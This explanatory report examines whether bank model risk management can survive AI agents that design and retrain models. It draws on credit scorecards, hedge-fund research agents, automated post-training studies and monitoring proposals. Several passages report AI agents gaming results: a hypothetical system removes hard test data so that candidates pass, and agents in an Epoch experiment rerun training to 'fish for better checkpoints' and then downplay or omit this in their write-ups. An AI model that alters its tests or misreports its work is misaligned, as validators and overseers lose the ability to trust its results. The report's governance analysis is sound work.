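# Can model risk management survive when models design and retrain other models?

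## What model risk management requires and how machines come to make models

Banks use model risk management to find and limit the harm their quantitative models can do. A model here is a method that turns input data into estimates that people use for decisions, such as the chance that a borrower defaults or the value of a bond that rarely trades. Model risk is the chance of harm from those decisions when the model is wrong, or when someone uses a sound model for a purpose it does not fit. For fifteen years, American banks worked from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model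 Risk Management* (2026), and a matching bulletin, OCC (2026), withdrew the OCC's own older texts on the subject. The field still takes its working vocabulary from the 2011 guidance.

The plainest reason to review models is that a faulty one can cause lending losses that are slow to appear. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for examiners, describes a bank whose model wrongly indicates that applicants with a certain score meet its standards. The bank keeps lending to them, and by the time the missed payments appear, it holds a large portfolio of accounts much riskier than it planned for, which hurts its earnings, liquidity and capital. Misuse does similar damage. In a bulletin on credit scoring, OCC (1997) reported that its examiners had recently found banks using scoring models on products, applicants or regions the models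 weren't built for, staff without the training to monitor performance, and inconsistent use of the models, including excessive overrides of the scores.

In 2011 the regulators grouped both kinds of failure together as model risk. Mark Levonian, then the OCC's senior deputy comptroller for economics, said in the news release (OCC 2011) that the aim was for banks to treat model risk like their other risks, by finding its sources, judging its size and controlling it.

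### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as having three components: one that takes in data and assumptions, one that processes them into estimates, and one that turns the estimates into reports people can use. The output had to be quantitative, but the inputs could be expert opinion. They said risk rises with a model's complexity, the uncertainty about its inputs, how widely the bank uses it, and how much depends on the result. They also told banks to assess models together, because models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

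They then asked for sound development, validation and governance. Developers begin by writing down the model's purpose. They explain the theory behind the design, show that the data suit it, compare it with alternatives, and test the model under ordinary and extreme conditions to find where it stops working. For governance, the board and senior managers set policies, make named people responsible for each model, keep a record of all models, and give someone the authority to restrict a model's use.

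The regulators held that developers' experience and judgement greatly influence which inputs and methods go into a model, and that this subjectivity makes the surrounding controls more important. The controls therefore exist partly to examine the developers' judgement.

Validation is the checking that a model is soundly designed, works as intended and keeps working. It has three parts:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness covers the design. Reviewers examine the documents and evidence behind the choice of method, variables and data, and ask whether the judgement that went into them was well informed.
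- Ongoing monitoring covers the model in use. Staff check that the inputs are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that changes in customers or markets have not undermined the design. They also compare the output with that of other models.
- Outcomes analysis sets the model's estimates beside what actually happened. A backtest, which runs the model on a past period that its developers did not use, is one form of it.

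All of this relies on effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have the right incentives when they are separate from the people who built the model and when their pay and standing reward criticism. They are competent when they know both the mathematics and the business. Their influence comes from explicit authority and the backing of senior managers, and the best sign of it is a record of models that the bank changed after review. The regulators judged independence more by what reviewers do and achieve than by reporting lines.

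The regulators argued that the people who use a model every day should not be its only critics, because users complain selectively. A manager rarely disputes a favourable estimate, and may take a run of good results as proof that the model is safe.

### One scorecard from proposal to monitoring

A credit scorecard is about the simplest model that goes through the whole process. It assigns points to facts on a loan application, such as income or length of employment, and adds them up. The bank lends if the total is above a cut-off. The example here is an invented bank that wants a scorecard for a new credit card. The roles below follow the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), an examiners' handbook that described the "three lines" arrangement common in banks: business units that create risk, independent risk staff who assess it, and internal audit, which checks the other two.

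The head of the card business proposes the model and becomes its owner, answerable for its use and performance. The proposal states that the model's purpose is to rank new applicants for this card by their chance of falling 90 days behind on payments within 24 months. That wording constrains later choices about the model. In workshop slides on building scoring models, OCC (2006) cautioned that a model selected for separating high risk from low may predict the likelihood of default poorly, so a scorecard good enough for accepting and refusing applicants may be no use for setting interest rates. Risk staff then rate the model's importance, which determines how deeply they will review it.

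Developers, who also sit in the first line, now collect 80,000 past accounts, mark each one good or bad, and fit an equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Here p is the chance that an account goes bad, the x's are twelve facts about the applicant, and the b's are weights that the developers estimate from the 80,000 accounts. The developers then convert the weights into points so that every additional 20 points halves the odds of going bad. If a score of 600 means one bad account for every 30 good ones, a default rate of about 3.2 percent, then 620 means one for every 60 good ones, or about 1.6 percent.

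The arithmetic is easy, but the developers had to use judgement in deciding which accounts to include, counting 90 days late as bad when 60 would also have been defensible, choosing these twelve facts over thirty others, and settling on an equation this simple. Because the data didn't force any of those choices, the file that goes to the second line has to contain the finished scorecard, the data and a description of their gaps, the code, the test results (including the bad ones), the alternatives the developers rejected, and the limits they know about. The standard in the 2011 guidance was that someone unfamiliar with the model should be able to understand from the documents how it works, what it assumes and where it fails.

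Validators in the second line test the claims in the file. They rerun the code, change the inputs slightly to see whether scores jump, and build a rival model, often called a challenger or benchmark, for comparison. At the invented bank, they find two problems. All 80,000 accounts belong to people the bank accepted under its old rules, so the sample has little information about the kind of applicant the bank used to reject. The weight on years at the current address also changes sharply with the year of the sample. Their validation report describes both problems and what they want done about them.

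Risk staff exercise their influence when they decide whether to approve a model. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under tight constraints, until they are fixed. In this example, the developers drop the address variable, and the risk staff approve the scorecard with a cut-off of 620 instead of 600 for the first year. In a small bank, developers and validators may report to the same person. The OCC handbook suggested sending their disagreements to a management committee and having that person abstain from the vote.

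The bank then records the scorecard in its model inventory. The entry lists the version, owner, purpose, inputs, restrictions, known problems, the names of those who built and validated the model, the dates of past and planned reviews, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. A variant different enough to need its own validation gets its own entry.

Monitoring starts on the first day of use. The owner's staff send the validators regular reports on who is applying, how scores are shifting and how often loan officers override them. If the people whom officers approve against the score repay better than the scorecard predicted, the scorecard probably needs rebuilding. The full outcomes analysis has to wait 24 months, because it checks whether new accounts go bad within that period. In the meantime, the bank watches for early signs such as first missed payments. The bank also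 reviews each model at least once a year, as the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), repeats.

Internal audit, the third line, checks that the scorecard was validated on time, that the inventory is accurate, that the bank followed its own procedure for updates, and that the validators had the skill, standing and incentive to report bad news. It does not validate the scorecard again. The OCC handbook pointed out that developers and validators tend to have very similar training, so they consult each other informally, which can unintentionally erode the separation between them.

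### Four degrees of automation

Software can take over building this scorecard to different degrees, depending on which of the developers' decisions a person still makes.

The mildest form is *scheduled retraining of a fixed design*. On the first of each month, a program adds the newest accounts to the sample, estimates the weights again and puts the new points into use. People chose the twelve facts, the definition of a bad account and the form of the equation, and none of that changes. But nobody decides whether each new set of weights should replace the last one. A developer doing the job by hand would notice if higher income had started to lower applicants' scores, and would ask why. A bank can program a rule that rejects any version in which a weight changes sign, but such rules catch only the oddities somebody thought of in advance.

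The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC already covered this case in principle. The agencies wanted independent review of recalibrations and recommended running the old and adjusted models side by side against real outcomes before switching. The OCC handbook added that a bank's policies may set how often to validate AI models whose parameters update frequently as data arrive. By the time the first month's borrowers have completed their 24 months, however, the bank has replaced the scorecard 24 times, so the outcomes analysis describes a version it no longer uses.

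With *automated search over many designs*, the program also chooses the facts and the kind of equation. Staff give it 40 candidate facts, several kinds of equation and a measure of success, such as how well a design ranks accounts that they held back from training. There are about 5.6 billion ways to choose 12 facts from 40, even with the same kind of equation. The program tries a few thousand designs and returns the best. A developer who includes length of employment can explain why a steady job should bear on repayment, whereas the search shows only that including it improved the measure. A validator assessing conceptual soundness must then either supply a rationale afterwards, which is a poor check, or rely more on how the model behaves. The validator must also discount the winning design's test result, because it is the best of thousands on the same data, and can do so only if the handover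 includes a record of the rejected designs.

Some of this is old. The FDIC chapter, parts of which date from 2007, described software that many large card lenders used to test "challenger" strategies on some of their accounts while the existing "champion" strategy ran on the rest. That software helped managers develop and compare strategies. In automated search, the program also generates the candidates.

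The next degree is *an agent that chooses data, writes code and reports results*. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what it finds. The head of the card business describes the product and asks for a scorecard. The agent queries the bank's databases, chooses the accounts for the sample, defines a bad account, writes and runs the code, and drafts the development report. The agent, rather than a person, now frames the problem and decides what the report mentions. Suppose it discards every account with no recorded income, and most of those belong to self-employed people. The scorecard will be unreliable for the self-employed because of one line of code that no person considered, and the report might not disclose it.

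When an agent develops a model, the validator has different evidence to work with. The 2011 guidance treated a model's developer as an important source of information, though never as an objective or sufficient one. A human developer can answer questions in a meeting and has a reputation to lose, whereas an agent's report and its answers to follow-up questions are all outputs of the process under review. But an agent can leave a complete log of its queries and code, which is more than many human developers leave, and a validator can rerun all of it.

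The bank also has to review the agent that builds the scorecard. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, separates agents from ordinary models because agents take consequential actions, while ordinary models only emit predictions. The paper expresses the expected harm from one agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning how far the damage spreads. A scorecard can only be wrong about applicants, but an agent with access to the bank's systems can also overwrite a table or put an unapproved version into use, which validating the scorecard does nothing to prevent.

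The last case is *a system that revises its own code, training or tests*. The bank gives it the standing task of keeping the scorecard accurate, and it changes how it works as results come in. Suppose the bank requires every candidate to rank borrowers well on accounts from a recession year, and most candidates fail. If the system removes the recession year from the test data, more candidates pass and its measured success rises, so it keeps the revision. The bank then no longer decides what counts as good enough. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the system selects revisions that raise its measured success.

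A reviewer with a stable set of tests can still examine a system that has rewritten its own search code or training routine. If the system rewrites the tests, passing them no longer means the same thing. Under the 2011 guidance, only approved parties could alter a model's code, and the bank had to log every change so that auditors could trace it. A bank that applied this rule strictly would keep the tests where the system cannot write to them. The system could still revise itself, but it would be much easier to govern because the tests would stay fixed.

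These degrees measure how much of model-building people have handed to machines, but they are a poor guide to danger. A mortgage scorecard that a large lender retrains every month can do more harm than a self-revising system that decides who receives a leaflet. A bank may also combine degrees, for example by letting software search for designs once a year and retraining the selected one every month.

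Effective challenge may still be possible when a model has no human author, because the definition describes the people who challenge a model and does not specify who or what built it. Banks have long used credit scores from outside vendors who keep the workings confidential, and the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that reviewers of such models would have to rely more on sensitivity tests, benchmarks and the bank's own results. But those reviewers could expect the vendor to state the model's limits and supply evidence of how it had built the model, and people had made the choices behind that evidence.

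Each condition is harder to meet without those people. Competence used to include the ability to follow a colleague's reasoning, but there may now be no reasoning to follow. Incentives came from separating reviewers from builders, which means less if the same AI system builds the model and helps review it. Influence depended on a model staying unchanged long enough for someone to stop it. The question is what must remain true for review to count as effective challenge when no person wrote the model.

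## How much model-making has been handed to machines

The four degrees of automation have reached different stages. Scheduled retraining and automated search predate language models. Genetic programming is a form of automated search in which software recombines and selects candidate formulas over many generations. *Alpha-GPT*, a paper by Wang, Yuan and colleagues about a research system for finding trading signals, classes it as a traditional method. Agents that choose data, write code and report results have moved from demonstrations into live use at some investment firms, where people approve their output. Systems that revise their own methods are still mostly research projects.

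### A hedge fund's research agent

In July 2025 Man Numeric, the quantitative equity unit of Man Group, announced that it had begun using an agent called AlphaGPT to devise trading signals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). Man Group is the world's largest listed hedge fund. A trading signal is a rule that turns data into a view of which shares will do well, so it is a model in the sense used here. (The agent has no connection with the academic system of nearly the same name.)

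In AI Street's interview *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Numeric, said that AlphaGPT proposes a signal, writes the code and runs the backtest before any person sees the output. It can do in minutes what takes a researcher days. It must first state a hypothesis and an economic reason for it. Neither AlphaGPT nor a human researcher may reverse a signal after seeing the results, because swapping "buy" and "sell" would turn a rule that lost money on past data into one that made money. Developers then read the code line by line. A signal that passes the investment committee's thresholds goes into live trading, where staff compare its returns with the research results and with how quickly they expected it to fade.

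Several dozen signals had passed by the time Hedgeweek relayed Bloomberg's report, in which Fang declined to call the system an autopilot and pointed to its many checkpoints. WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* reports that Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, made the same point at a conference, saying that human committees still vet strategies that originate with AI. The agent is in live use as a model developer, and people approve its work.

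*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by Sury, a finance academic at the University of Texas, describes AlphaGPT more modestly. It says that AlphaGPT drafts trade rationales and spots anomalies in data, and that funds like Man Group do not let language models generate buy and sell signals autonomously. Fang's account, which has the agent doing more, is probably the better guide because it is first-hand. In both accounts, people make the decisions. Sury adds that Bridgewater, another large hedge fund, requires portfolio managers to sign off on any trade its system suggests. Bridgewater's chief executive has said that the firm's $2 billion AI fund produces returns unrelated to those of its human investors, according to AI Street's newsletter.

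The most important figure missing from the accounts of AlphaGPT is how many signals the committee turned down. Several dozen approvals out of a hundred proposals would suggest a capable researcher or a lenient committee, while the same number out of fifty thousand would suggest a search so wide that some of the approved signals were bound to be lucky. Man Group has also not said in these accounts how much money follows the signals or how they have performed. Nor can examples from a few large firms that chose to talk to journalists establish how common such agents are in finance, let alone in bank lending.

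### Agents that trade without a committee

Some agents already trade with nobody approving each decision. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, recorded two groups of them on cryptocurrency markets. The authors work for DX Research Group, which built both systems. The record covers two periods, of 21 and 69 days, nearly twelve weeks apart, though they call it a six-month record.

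The first group, in February and March 2026, consisted of 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real cryptocurrency. About every five minutes, a language model reviewed each account and chose to buy, sell or wait. Only 16.2 percent of the accounts finished with a profit, partly because of a deliberately high fee of 2.3 percent on each trade. The second group, from June to August, traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a price and never expire. Around 100 agents were active at a time, most of them trading simulated money at live prices. The agents made money on 41 percent of completed trades, compared with 50 percent for a comparable sample of human retail traders. They lost $217,000 over the first seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

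These agents did not design or retrain models, but their record matters to model risk management because a validator who tested only the language model would have missed the effects of a user setting and a list of contracts. Users of the second system set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step raised leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, by about 0.4. Market conditions barely affected leverage. Its median was five times in calm markets and the same when volatility was nearly six times as high, while the share of positions that ended in forced liquidation rose from 0.7 to 4.3 percent. The agents also saw a list of the three contracts that had risen most, and they chose the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. Barton and colleagues call this their one clean causal result.

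Written instructions were a weak control. The developers tried making agents calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents that did so chose the same position sizes anyway and were liquidated more often than the rest. The developers estimated that a fixed rule closing each position at a set loss or gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percent per position, not enough to make the group profitable.

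An agent may also choose differently when rerun, which complicates validation. In a replay of past situations, the developers had three models choose a trade and repeated each choice three times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its answer in 35 percent of situations, and two Qwen models, from the family that most of the live agents used, did so in 90 to 95 percent. The changes did not measurably affect the quality of the trades, which was no better than chance.

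These results are weak evidence of how agents would perform at a bank. The markets were unusual, and nearly all the agents ran on one family of models. The simulated accounts also left out some real costs, so the losses with real money would probably have been larger. The developers have retracted three of their earlier findings, which is a reason to be careful with the remaining ones but also to take them more seriously.

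### How a machine retrains another model

Post-training is the further training of a language model that already has general abilities, usually to make it better at particular tasks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImproveAnyTask*, automated the whole cycle for a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. The agent doing the work ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, which the training never changed. People supplied the task, the scoring method and a limit of three rounds or 24 hours on the equivalent of eight Nvidia H20 chips. Each round goes like this:

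1. The agent scores the current model on a validation set, about 15 percent of the questions in a benchmark. The other 85 percent stay out of its reach until the end.
2. It sorts the wrong answers by suspected cause and tests the doubtful causes without any training. If it suspects that answers are being cut off, for example, it raises the length limit and counts how many become correct. It then picks the problem whose repair would add most to the score.
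3. It searches the research literature for remedies, prepares a few training examples for each, and estimates which remedy would help this particular model.
4. It turns the chosen remedy into a full set of training data and settings, often using a larger model to write the answers. A short trial run catches faulty data and code.
5. It trains a candidate and scores it on the same validation questions. If the score rises, the candidate replaces the current model. If not, the next round starts again from the old one.

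The estimate in step 3 compares directions of change. For any set of examples, a gradient gives the direction in which to move the model's weights to reduce its errors on them. The agent computes one direction for the remedy, one for the corrections it wants, and one for each existing skill it has decided to protect. Each remedy then gets a score:

score = cos(remedy, corrections) + β × min(0, lowest cos(remedy, protected skill))

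Here cos is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed, and β sets how heavily to penalise damage. If β is 1, a remedy with a similarity of 0.40 to the corrections and −0.25 to the skill it harms most scores 0.15. When no remedy scores above zero, the agent drops the problem and moves to the next. It may choose a lower-scoring remedy if it records why.

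A day's work with no person choosing the data produced large gains. The average score across 13 tasks rose from 34.5 to 51.9 percent for the basic version of the model, and from 46.4 to 57.7 percent for a version its makers had already post-trained. On one coding test, the basic version's score rose from 19.6 to 61.6 percent.

A model reviewer can learn more from one failure, on a test of graduate-level knowledge, where all three attempts to improve the already post-trained version failed. The procedure for selecting a final model chose only among the newly trained candidates, so the reported model scored about two points lower than the original. A bank that compares each challenger with the model in use would have kept the original. Yao and colleagues offer possible explanations, including training data that covered the wrong subjects, but could not settle on one.

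The experiment shows that an agent can run the cycle on a small model when the task has a clear score, but not that the resulting model is fit for use. The rule in step 5 requires only a higher score on the target task, so a candidate can pass after losing abilities that nobody measured. The agent also decides which skills to protect. Each average comes from only two runs per task.

A few projects also let software change its own methods. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them in its survey of earlier work. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a growing archive of coding agents that modify their own code and survive according to their scores on programming tests. AIDE2 improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. Both use outside benchmarks to decide which changes to keep, so neither is the harder case of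 a system that rewrites its own tests.

### What frontier developers report

Judging by public evidence, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have gone further than banks in automating their own work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wrote that, for now, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

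By mid-August OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured growth by what the usage would cost at OpenAI's public prices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. None of this measures how much research AI does, because an agent can work for three days on something a person would have skipped. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably lags behind such figures.

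The nearest thing to an outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. This does not mean that AI does 80 percent of the research. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

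Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions.

Developers' documents can also leave out a machine's part in making a model. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped to post-train a smaller one, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document published with the models, does not mention Sol's role. The card does state that none of the three models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but a validator at a bank would expect the development file to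 record that one model had helped to train another.

### Where agents still fail at research

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether agents can do original AI research on their own. Epoch AI's experiment, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), was the more tightly measured. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong recent one by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method.

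Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Adjusted for that slowdown, the figure falls to 15 percent. This small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs when they stopped making progress and benefiting from the lucky ones. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also fell short of the original result. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, used part of the published method without crediting it.

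Owen and Bye compared the agents with a single human invention, so their percentages do not measure general research ability. Prime Intellect, a company that ran its own autonomous research trials with recent models, also found no fundamentally new method, so the finding is less likely to be specific to one task.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra money for computing. The papers' authors graded the results as if reviewing for a conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

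The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Graders found the agents' first hypotheses similar to the authors' own. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small or hand-picked datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of these faults, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent.

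Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The tasks may explain the difference, since Epoch's agents had a score to raise while those in the Kirgis study had a question to answer, but two small experiments cannot establish that. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the choice of model or software is less likely to explain the outcome.

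The tasks in both experiments were much harder than building most banking models. A credit scorecard doesn't require a new training method, and much of the work consists of things the agents did well, such as assembling data, writing code and running tests. Their failure to produce original research is therefore weak evidence that they would fail to build a scorecard. Their mistakes are more likely to carry over. An agent that draws a broad conclusion from a small, convenient sample could do the same with loan records, and if it does not report its repeated runs, a validator could not tell how much of a good test result was luck.

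## The argument that reviewing models one at a time breaks down

People who doubt that model risk management can survive automated model-making mostly accept the idea of effective challenge. They doubt the usual routine, in which validators examine one model, write a report and come back a year later. That routine relies on five assumptions:

- The model stays the same between reviews.
- A developer can explain the design.
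- The bank's inventory is complete.
- Models change more slowly than validators can review them.
- The faults of different models are largely separate.

Each assumption supports a particular part of validation, so a bank loses something specific when one of them fails.

### The model stays the same

When a model changes often, like the scorecard retrained every month, its validation report and outcomes analysis both describe versions the bank no longer uses. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that the 2011 guidance and its successors assume a model will give consistent outputs for consistent inputs until its next review. A system that keeps retraining violates that assumption by design. They describe a hypothetical hedge fund with a trading signal that has done well for eighteen months. The signal retrains monthly and depends on an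 outside vendor's language model, and nobody has looked at its internal weights for over a year.

They use a simulation to show how such a system's decision rule, or policy, can drift without breaking any limit. In each period the system chooses a position size z from the cost of trading, c, and other inputs, η:

z = η − θc, kept between −1.5 and 1.5

Here θ measures how strongly the system reacts to cost. It is 0.2 for the first 300 periods, under the policy that validators approved, and then jumps to 1.2. No position exceeds the limit, so an ordinary trading control raises no alarm, and profits might even improve.

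The relationship between costs and decisions does change. Aldridge and Krawciw's monitor estimates how much the system would lose, by its own objective, if it acted on the average cost instead of the actual one. As long as the limit rarely binds, that loss is half of θ times the variance of c, which is 0.10 before the jump. After the jump it would be 0.60, but it is 0.53 because the limit holds some positions back. The monitor detected the change after 7 periods when it could rerun the policy on hypothetical costs, and after 55 when it had only the observed costs and decisions. That gap is unusually wide, since over many repeated runs the monitor was about three times slower without rerun access.

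A second simulation is closer to lending. After a retrain, a fraud model starts using a feature that doesn't predict fraud but is a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. Among the 30 percent of transactions with that feature, the share of legitimate payments the model declines rises from 11.2 to 25.4 percent. Among the rest, it falls from 11.2 to 5.3 percent. The overall rate only rises from 11.2 to 11.3 percent, so a bank that monitored only that rate would see almost no change.

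Both simulations use sudden changes and a monitor suited to them, so they show that a bank could detect this kind of drift, but not how quickly it would do so in practice. The monitor also needs an approved level to compare against, and someone must review the model first to set that level.

A vendor can also change a model without the bank changing anything. Aldridge and Krawciw cite research in which replacing a small academic language model with an industrial-scale one roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of a strategy that trades on news. After a change that large, the bank is running a different model from the one it validated, even though its own code is the same.

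### A developer can explain the design

Evaluation of conceptual soundness suffers most when no person made the design choices. An agent can give reasons for its choices, but they may not be the real ones. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) cites experiments in which language models' stated reasoning left out inputs that had influenced their answers. If a validator asks why an agent dropped applicants with no recorded income, the agent may give a sensible reason that had little to do with its decision.

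This objection is weaker than it looks, because human developers rationalise too and banks already manage with vendors' confidential models. The bank mainly loses a quick way to find weaknesses. A developer who admits that the data on self-employed applicants were thin saves the validator weeks of searching. Without that help, the validator has to find the gap by testing the model on many groups of applicants, which is slower but possible.

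### The inventory is complete

Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that much of what an inventory records about an agent is settled only while the agent runs. An agent chooses its tools as it works and may hand part of a task to another agent. Its purpose can change when somebody edits a prompt, and its validation can become outdated when the vendor updates the underlying model. An inventory entry that was accurate when it was written may therefore no longer be accurate.

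The proposed remedy is to use the inventory to control which agents can run. Software scans the agents' configuration files and registers each agent along with the other agents it relies on. An agent without a current validation cannot run. These dependencies form a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

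In a simulated bank with 17 agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj made the agent that executes trades fail. The system blocked the two agents that used its output directly, which monitored position limits and calculated exposure to trading partners. It also blocked four agents further downstream, including a report formatter three steps from the failure. The other ten kept running. To show how deeply each blocked agent was involved, the system added 15 points to its risk score for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one, so the report formatter gained 25. An ordinary inventory would still have listed the report formatter as validated.

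The number six follows from the blocking rule and the shape of the graph, so it isn't evidence of how failures spread in a real bank. The rule also ignores how much an agent relies on the one that failed, so in a bank where most agents are connected, one failure could stop nearly everything. The graph comes from dependencies that people declare in the configuration files, so an agent that calls another without declaring it could still escape the block, which is the problem the inventory was meant to solve.

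Narayanan and Nagaraj also propose a way to detect drift in an agent's reasoning. Their example is an agent that keeps approving 73 percent of credit applications but has begun approving them for different reasons. A check on the approval rate would miss this. Their method compares the text in which the agent reasons before it acts:

1. During validation, the bank records at least 500 examples of reasoning from each high-risk agent. Validators read at least a tenth of them and confirm that the reasoning is acceptable.
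2. Software converts each example into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averages the lists.
3. In live use, the software computes the same average for the latest 100 examples. The drift is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is 0 when they point the same way.
4. To learn how much drift chance alone produces, the software repeatedly draws random samples of 500 and 100 from the validation examples and compares them. For a high-risk agent, the alarm threshold is the level that only 5 percent of these comparisons exceed.
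5. Drift up to one and a half times the threshold sends a sample of the reasoning to a person. Anything larger, or a smaller alarm that nobody resolves in time, takes the agent offline and blocks those downstream.

The sample sizes in step 4 strongly affect the rate of false alarms. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold by splitting the validation examples into two equal halves, about 90 percent of healthy high-risk agents set off the alarm, because an average of 100 live examples is noisier than an average of 250. With matching sizes, the monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning they had altered and none of the ten unaltered agents. But they used artificial data instead of real reasoning, and the alterations were large. They also accept that stated reasoning is only a proxy for what the model does.

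Their rule for vendor updates shows how difficult this could be to run. When the vendor releases a new version of the underlying model, the bank must suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and validate again, with no exceptions for high- or medium-risk agents. A bank whose agents all used one vendor's model would have to suspend all its high- and medium-risk agents on the same day.

### Models change more slowly than reviews

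Suppose a bank has ten validators who work 48 weeks a year, and each review takes one of them six weeks. Each validator can complete eight reviews a year, so the team can complete 80. That is plenty for 40 models that people rebuild every year or two. If software retrains all 40 every week, however, the bank produces 2,080 versions a year and would need 260 validators to review them all.

Hiring the other 250 would not be enough, because each review would still take six weeks. By the time a validator reported on a version, the bank would have replaced it about six times. Validators can stop a model because the bank needs their approval before using it, but here they would be reporting on a version the bank had already used and replaced. To keep approval before use, the bank would have to hold each version back for six weeks, which would defeat much of the purpose of weekly retraining.

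Grouping models by risk greatly reduces the number of reviews. If 8 of the 40 models are high-risk and get four reviews a year, 12 are medium-risk and get two, and 20 are low-risk and get one, the total is 76 reviews, which the team can manage. But those reviews cover fewer than 4 percent of the versions, and each high-risk model goes through 13 versions per review. The reviewed version is good evidence about the other twelve if people have fixed the design and the weights move only slightly, but poor evidence if the software can choose new inputs or a new kind of equation each week.

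The bank could instead run an automatic check on every version and send only the unusual ones to validators. Fully reviewing each model once a year takes half the team's time. The other half would cover 40 more full reviews, or one version in 52. A check that wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless versions would produce about 104 false alarms a year, far more than the team could fully review. But if a validator could dismiss each false alarm in a day, all 104 would take one person about 21 weeks, leaving the team time for 36 full reviews of versions that looked seriously wrong.

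So the workload is manageable, provided most alarms are quick to resolve. But the bank now relies on the automatic check for nearly every version. If the check misses a type of error, it will miss it in all 40 models, so validators have to examine the check at least as carefully as any of the models.

### The faults of different models are separate

Reviewing models one at a time makes most sense when their errors are unrelated, because some errors then offset others and a second model is a useful check on the first. The 2011 guidance advises assessing models together, but a validator who reviews one agent at a time may approve a hundred agents built on the same underlying model without anyone asking what would happen if that model had a fault.

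In their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee work out the consequences by moving from the risk of one agent to the risk of a whole group. (Sriram Nagaraj also co-wrote *Recursive Governance*, so the two works are not independent support for the same view.) In the monograph's main example, each agent causes an average of 0.15 units of harm through its own faults. There is also a 3 percent chance that a fault in the shared model hits every agent at once and adds 1 unit to each. Expected harm per agent is therefore 0.18 units.

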